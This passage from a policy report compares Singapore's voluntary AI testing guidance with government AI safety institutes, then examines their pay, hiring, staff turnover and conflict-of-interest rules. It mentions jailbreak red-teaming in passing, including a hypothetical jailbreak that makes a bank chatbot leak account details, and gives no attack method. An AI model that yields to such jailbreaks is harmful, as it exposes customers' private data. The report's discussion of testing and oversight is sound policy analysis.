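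Suppose a testing firm finds that a well-known jailbreak makes a bank's chatbot reveal account details. Under the starter kit, the bank decides whether the result is acceptable and what to do about it. From October 2028, when all of the MAS guidelines apply, a supervisor could also ask why the bank's controls missed the flaw. If the flaw is in a foreign company's model, MAS can press the bank to add filters or change supplier, but the guidelines give MAS no authority over the developer.

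### The case for guidance instead of law

Singapore does not develop any of the leading models, and the version of its SEA-LION model that participants tested in 2024 was built on Google's Gemma 2. Singapore would have even less leverage over foreign developers than Britain does if it demanded access to unreleased models by law. Companies that use the models in Singapore are much easier to reach, and the starter kit gives them practical work they can do without the developer's permission.

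Guidance is also easier to revise. IMDA went from the draft starter kit to version 1.0 in about eight months, added a risk and promised further updates. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong defends principles on similar grounds, saying they let firms apply risk management proportionately as AI changes. The speed advantage is smaller at MAS, where almost three years will pass between the first consultation and the date the last parts of the guidelines apply.

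A small country also benefits from guidance that fits other countries' standards. IMDA has mapped its older AI Verify testing framework to NIST's risk management framework and to an international standard for managing AI, so a company can reuse much of its work across all three. IMDA and Rwanda's technology ministry also wrote an AI playbook for small states, which covers shortages of money, data and skilled people. Those shortages would make it hard for many small states to staff a British-style institute.

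The main objection is that companies do not have to follow the guidance. Companies that volunteer for tests probably take safety more seriously than those that do not, so the program may have the least effect on the products that need it most. IMDA is also responsible for promoting the digital economy, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies that take part.

A company that finds a universal jailbreak while testing its application can add filters to its own product, but it can't retrain the underlying model. The starter kit doesn't require it to tell the developer, IMDA or other companies that use the same model, so those companies' customers could remain exposed.

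Evidence of how widely companies use the guidance comes mostly from IMDA and the companies themselves. The pilot had 33 participants and 60 companies commented on the draft, which indicates some interest but not how many companies follow the guidance. Resaro, an AI testing company, describes in *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* how it worked with IMDA and Singapore Airlines to test the airline's search assistant. According to Marketing-Interactive, IMDA said that several organizations intended to use the chatbot guidelines. This evidence doesn't establish what share of Singapore's AI applications have been tested, or whether the tests made them safer.

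Researchers can easily get independent evidence from the chatbot cards, because companies are supposed to publish them. A researcher could list the most popular chatbots in Singapore, count how many have a card and check whether each card contains the statements IMDA asked for. Testers could then try the safeguards the companies describe.

For the starter kit, IMDA could ask companies in the sandbox to share their attack success rates and fixes in confidence, then publish the totals without naming the companies. Some companies might then decline to take part. But IMDA would learn how often common attacks succeed, and could use that evidence to decide whether to make any part of the kit compulsory. MAS will be in a stronger position from October 2027, when it can ask banks what they have tested and issue a binding notice if too many have done nothing.

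## Pay, contracts and conflicts of interest

Singapore leaves most of the attacks in its testing programs to private firms. A government that wants its own staff to test frontier models must compete with the developers for recruits while offering a fraction of the pay. The candidates who know these models best have usually worked for the developers, and some own shares in those companies.

### What each government offers

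| | Pay | Contract | Nationality and clearance | Time to hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £65,000 to £145,000 (2026) | 12 to 24 months in a 2024 advert | Almost any nationality for technical roles; basic checks for all, higher clearance for some | 23 researchers joined between October 2023 and early February 2024 |
| CAISI | $121,785 to $197,200 (2026) | Extendable up to four years; the first may be a trial year | US citizens; top-secret clearance for at least one cyber post | Adverts open for three to four weeks, with no ranking of applicants |
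| EU AI Office | About $55,000 to $120,000 (2025), lightly taxed | One year, extendable to six | EU citizens who know two EU languages | Several months; 18 months or more for two senior posts |

The British pay figures come from the AI Security Institute's job advert *Research Engineer* (2026), and the American figures from NIST's advert *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the EU range. It also reports that technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. AISI's top rate is about $195,000, nearly the same as CAISI's, so even a $1 million package is about five times either.

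AISI pays its engineers up to £145,000, made up of a civil service salary of £74,605 and a technical allowance of £70,395. Senior leaders can earn more. Many recruits still turned down multimillion-dollar packages to do what some called a "tour of duty", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

CAISI's citizenship rule excludes foreign researchers at American companies, even those skilled at breaking safeguards. One of its cyber posts also required applicants to already hold a top-secret clearance, which few people have unless they have worked with the military or intelligence agencies. Britain's rules are looser, but the highest level of vetting usually requires at least ten years of recent residence. AISI can therefore hire a foreign specialist quickly but may have to keep that person out of some classified work.

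Better pay would not help an institute recruit if it has no vacancies. None of the American center's six teams was hiring on September 30, 2026, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. The center's regular $10 million budget would cover salaries for about 50 people at the top of its pay range, with nothing left for benefits, offices or computing.

### Two years to find a scientist

The EU AI Office opened in mid-2024 without a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, as Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported. The Commission looked for an adviser among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, objected that the EU institutions were very unlikely to already employ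 a suitable scientist. They warned that the office would struggle to attract other technical staff without a well-qualified adviser.

The Commission advertised the adviser's post in November and December 2024 and received dozens of applications. It had still not chosen anyone the following May, according to *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025). The safety unit got its head in December 2025, after an 18-month wait. The job went to Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Alessandro Abate became the scientific adviser around the start of enforcement in August 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

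Both posts were therefore empty in the summer of 2025, when the code of practice came out and developers' duties took effect. The vacancies may have done little harm to the code, because outsiders drafted it. But the office lost a year in which a senior scientist could have recruited testers and prepared enforcement methods.

Junior recruits also face a slow process. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications by September 8 for about 40 contract posts during 2027, if the budget allows. The posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technologists, and the listed technical skills include jailbreaking. Recruits must pass the EU's general multiple-choice test for contract staff. The Commission keeps applications in a database and may contact the best matches when a post becomes vacant.

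A jailbreak specialist could apply in September, hear nothing for months and then be offered a one-year contract in Brussels. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Such a short contract also suits enforcement poorly. The Commission took two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act, so if it did not renew a tester's contract, the tester could be gone long before a company challenged the evidence.

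Nationality narrows the choice further. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, told Transformer that there was probably no formal quota for each country, but there was a political wish to balance staff by nationality. EU rules allow the institutions to hire non-EU citizens in some circumstances. However, when the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief economist in 2023, critics including President Macron of France objected and she withdrew.

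### Why AISI hired faster

Britain's AI Safety Institute got permission to bypass the fair and open competition that usually fills civil service posts. In a 2024 advert, it offered temporary posts that it labeled "not fair and open". Applicants could expect a coding test with a 72-hour deadline. The institute told people who did not meet the nationality rules to apply anyway, because it might be able to borrow them from their employer or another organization.

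*Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, helped AISI recruit. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology adviser, credits the arrangement with letting AISI compete for specialists in demand worldwide. Kate Owen, the commission's chief executive, said it had worked "not by lowering standards" but by applying the recruitment principles flexibly. The commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts as a safeguard, and it has since extended the approach to other organizations.

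The AI Security Institute's advert *Research Engineer, AISI* shows how the exceptions affected who could be hired. It offered £85,000 to £135,000, the same range as the 2024 advert, but through open competition and under the standard nationality rules. The institute could not sponsor a visa, so a Brazilian or Chinese engineer without the right to work in Britain could not have taken the job.

The AI Security Institute hired quickly. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and about 90 of its 250 staff were technical by August 2025. Its initial funding was more than double the EU office's €46.5 million, and it is in London, where many AI researchers already live. Its job was also simpler, because a research institute can start with a few good testers, whereas a regulator also needs lawyers and case managers before it can use what the testers find.

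### Who leaves

AISI asked recruits to stay for at least 12 months in its 2024 advert and 24 months in another, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*. Several well-known staff left after about two years. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder, left in August 2024 after two years in government, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Geoffrey Irving, who joined from Google DeepMind and became chief scientist, announced in 2026 that he was leaving. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* lists Yarin Gal as a former research director.

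The directors have changed as well. Adam Beaumont, previously at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott at the UK AISI, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell held the job. Collin Burns left CAISI after four days, and it had no permanent director in November, according to Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026).

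At least two people left the EU AI Office for AISI in 2025, while Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved from AISI to Brussels. Such moves keep expertise in government, but the office that loses someone still has to replace them. Irving did not return to a developer either. In *Reflections on AISI* he gives family reasons for moving back to California, where he planned to start a nonprofit and continue advising AISI. But prominent departures are poor evidence about ordinary testers. AISI could provide better evidence by publishing how many technical staff leave each year and how many join companies it tests.

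### Testing a former employer

Petropoulos and Reddel point out that the British and American institutes treated experience at leading AI companies as a measure of success in hiring. This experience is useful because AISI's researchers, according to The Star, do not receive information about how companies train their top models. A former employee must still keep trade secrets, but knows how developers build safeguards, what they usually test and which repairs are easy. Harry Law, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that writing rules on computing power or audits requires people who understand how companies train and release models.

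Experience at an AI company can make a tester less independent. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026) advertises work that could include reviewing developers' safety cases, their written arguments that a model is safe enough. The recruit's colleagues would include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. A reviewer might be lenient towards friends at a former employer, or towards a company that could offer them a job next year. A reviewer who owns shares in a rival company would have an incentive to be harsh, because a harsh review could delay the developer's launch.

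Officials who sell their shares in AI companies can give up large gains. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a stake worth $10,000 in early 2023 would be worth about $2.25 million, before allowing for dilution by new shares. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the British taskforce and probably missed most of that rise.

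Selling shares in an AI company does not change the assumptions a person formed while working there. When Irving left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames it partly on groupthink among company researchers. An institute that recruited only from the leading developers might test their models rigorously but overlook risks that all those developers had neglected.

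AISI has repeatedly jailbroken OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which is evidence against the simplest concern, that former employees will protect their old companies. It is much harder to tell whether industry ties affect which risks AISI studies or which findings it keeps private.

Critics also object to industry ties in posts that involve no testing. In 2026 the EU named Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs Siemens, as its AI envoy, weeks after the company helped roll back parts of the AI Act. Stan (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*, reports complaints that the choice gave industry lobbyists influence over policy. Private funding of congressional fellows raised a similar objection.

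### Rules on shares, recusal and later jobs

CAISI's technical recruits must file a financial disclosure form within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. The person who manages its relations with AI companies must file the same form. Ethics officials read the form, but it is confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the people testing a model own shares in its developer.

Section 208 of the US criminal code forbids officials to work on a matter that would directly affect their own finances, those of a spouse or minor child, or those of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. An official who owns shares in an affected company can sell them, stay out of the matter (recusal) or, in some cases, get a waiver. Federal ethics rules also normally keep officials out of specific cases involving a former employer for a year after they leave that employer, unless their agency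 authorizes them to take part.

Section 207 permanently bars former officials from trying to influence the government on someone else's behalf in a specific case that they worked on substantially. A CAISI tester who had evaluated a company's model could therefore leave government to work for that company, but could not argue that case before the government.

The EU's Staff Regulations, whose conduct rules also cover contract staff, forbid officials to handle matters in which a personal interest could impair their independence. Officials may not keep or acquire a stake in a company under their institution's authority if the stake is large enough to impair that independence. For two years after leaving, they must tell the institution about any new job. The institution can forbid the job or impose conditions if the work is related to their last three years of service and could conflict with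 the institution's interests.

The EU's rule on later jobs is stricter on paper because it can block the job itself. But an official judges each case, and a ban would be hard to justify for someone the Commission had employed for only a year. British civil servants may also need approval for some jobs after they leave. AISI's June 2026 adverts explain security checks in detail but do not mention shares in AI companies. A candidate from one of those companies would need to know the rules on shares before applying.

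### What stricter rules would cost

Governments could require technical staff to sell all shares in AI developers before they test a model. This would remove the clearest conflict, but it would deter some experienced candidates, especially those whose shares are hard to sell or rising quickly. Governments could reduce the cost as the United States does, by letting officials who must sell postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest in approved assets such as government bonds.

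Recusal costs less money but deprives the team of more expertise. Suppose a team has ten testers, including two former employees of each of three developers. If none of them test their old company's models, eight testers remain for each developer, which is manageable. But if only two people on the team can attack a biological classifier and both used to work at Anthropic, nobody can test Anthropic's classifier. A small center like CAISI could let such people help design an attack and have someone else grade the result and decide what to report.

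A long ban on joining developers afterwards would especially hurt recruitment at bodies that offer short contracts. Few engineers would accept a year in Brussels if they were then barred for two years from the best-paying employers in their field. The government could pay people during a ban, or restrict only work on the models they had tested. Requiring a long break between leaving a developer and joining a public body would be worse, because recruits' knowledge of current safeguards would be out of date when they arrived.

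Publishing declarations of interest would deter few experts, though some candidates would dislike the loss of privacy. The EU already publishes them for its scientific panel. Full-time testers often see more confidential material than panel members, so the case for disclosing their interests is stronger. An institute could at least list the companies each senior tester has worked for or owns shares in, without giving the amounts.

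Governments could also depend less on former company staff by training university researchers, as long as they check who funded the research. This would bring in a broader range of views but take time, and developers would try to hire the best graduates. Higher pay would help governments keep them. Paying 100 technical staff an extra £100,000 a year each would cost AISI £10 million a year before pensions and taxes. It would raise the top salary to £245,000, which is still about a third of a $1 million package.
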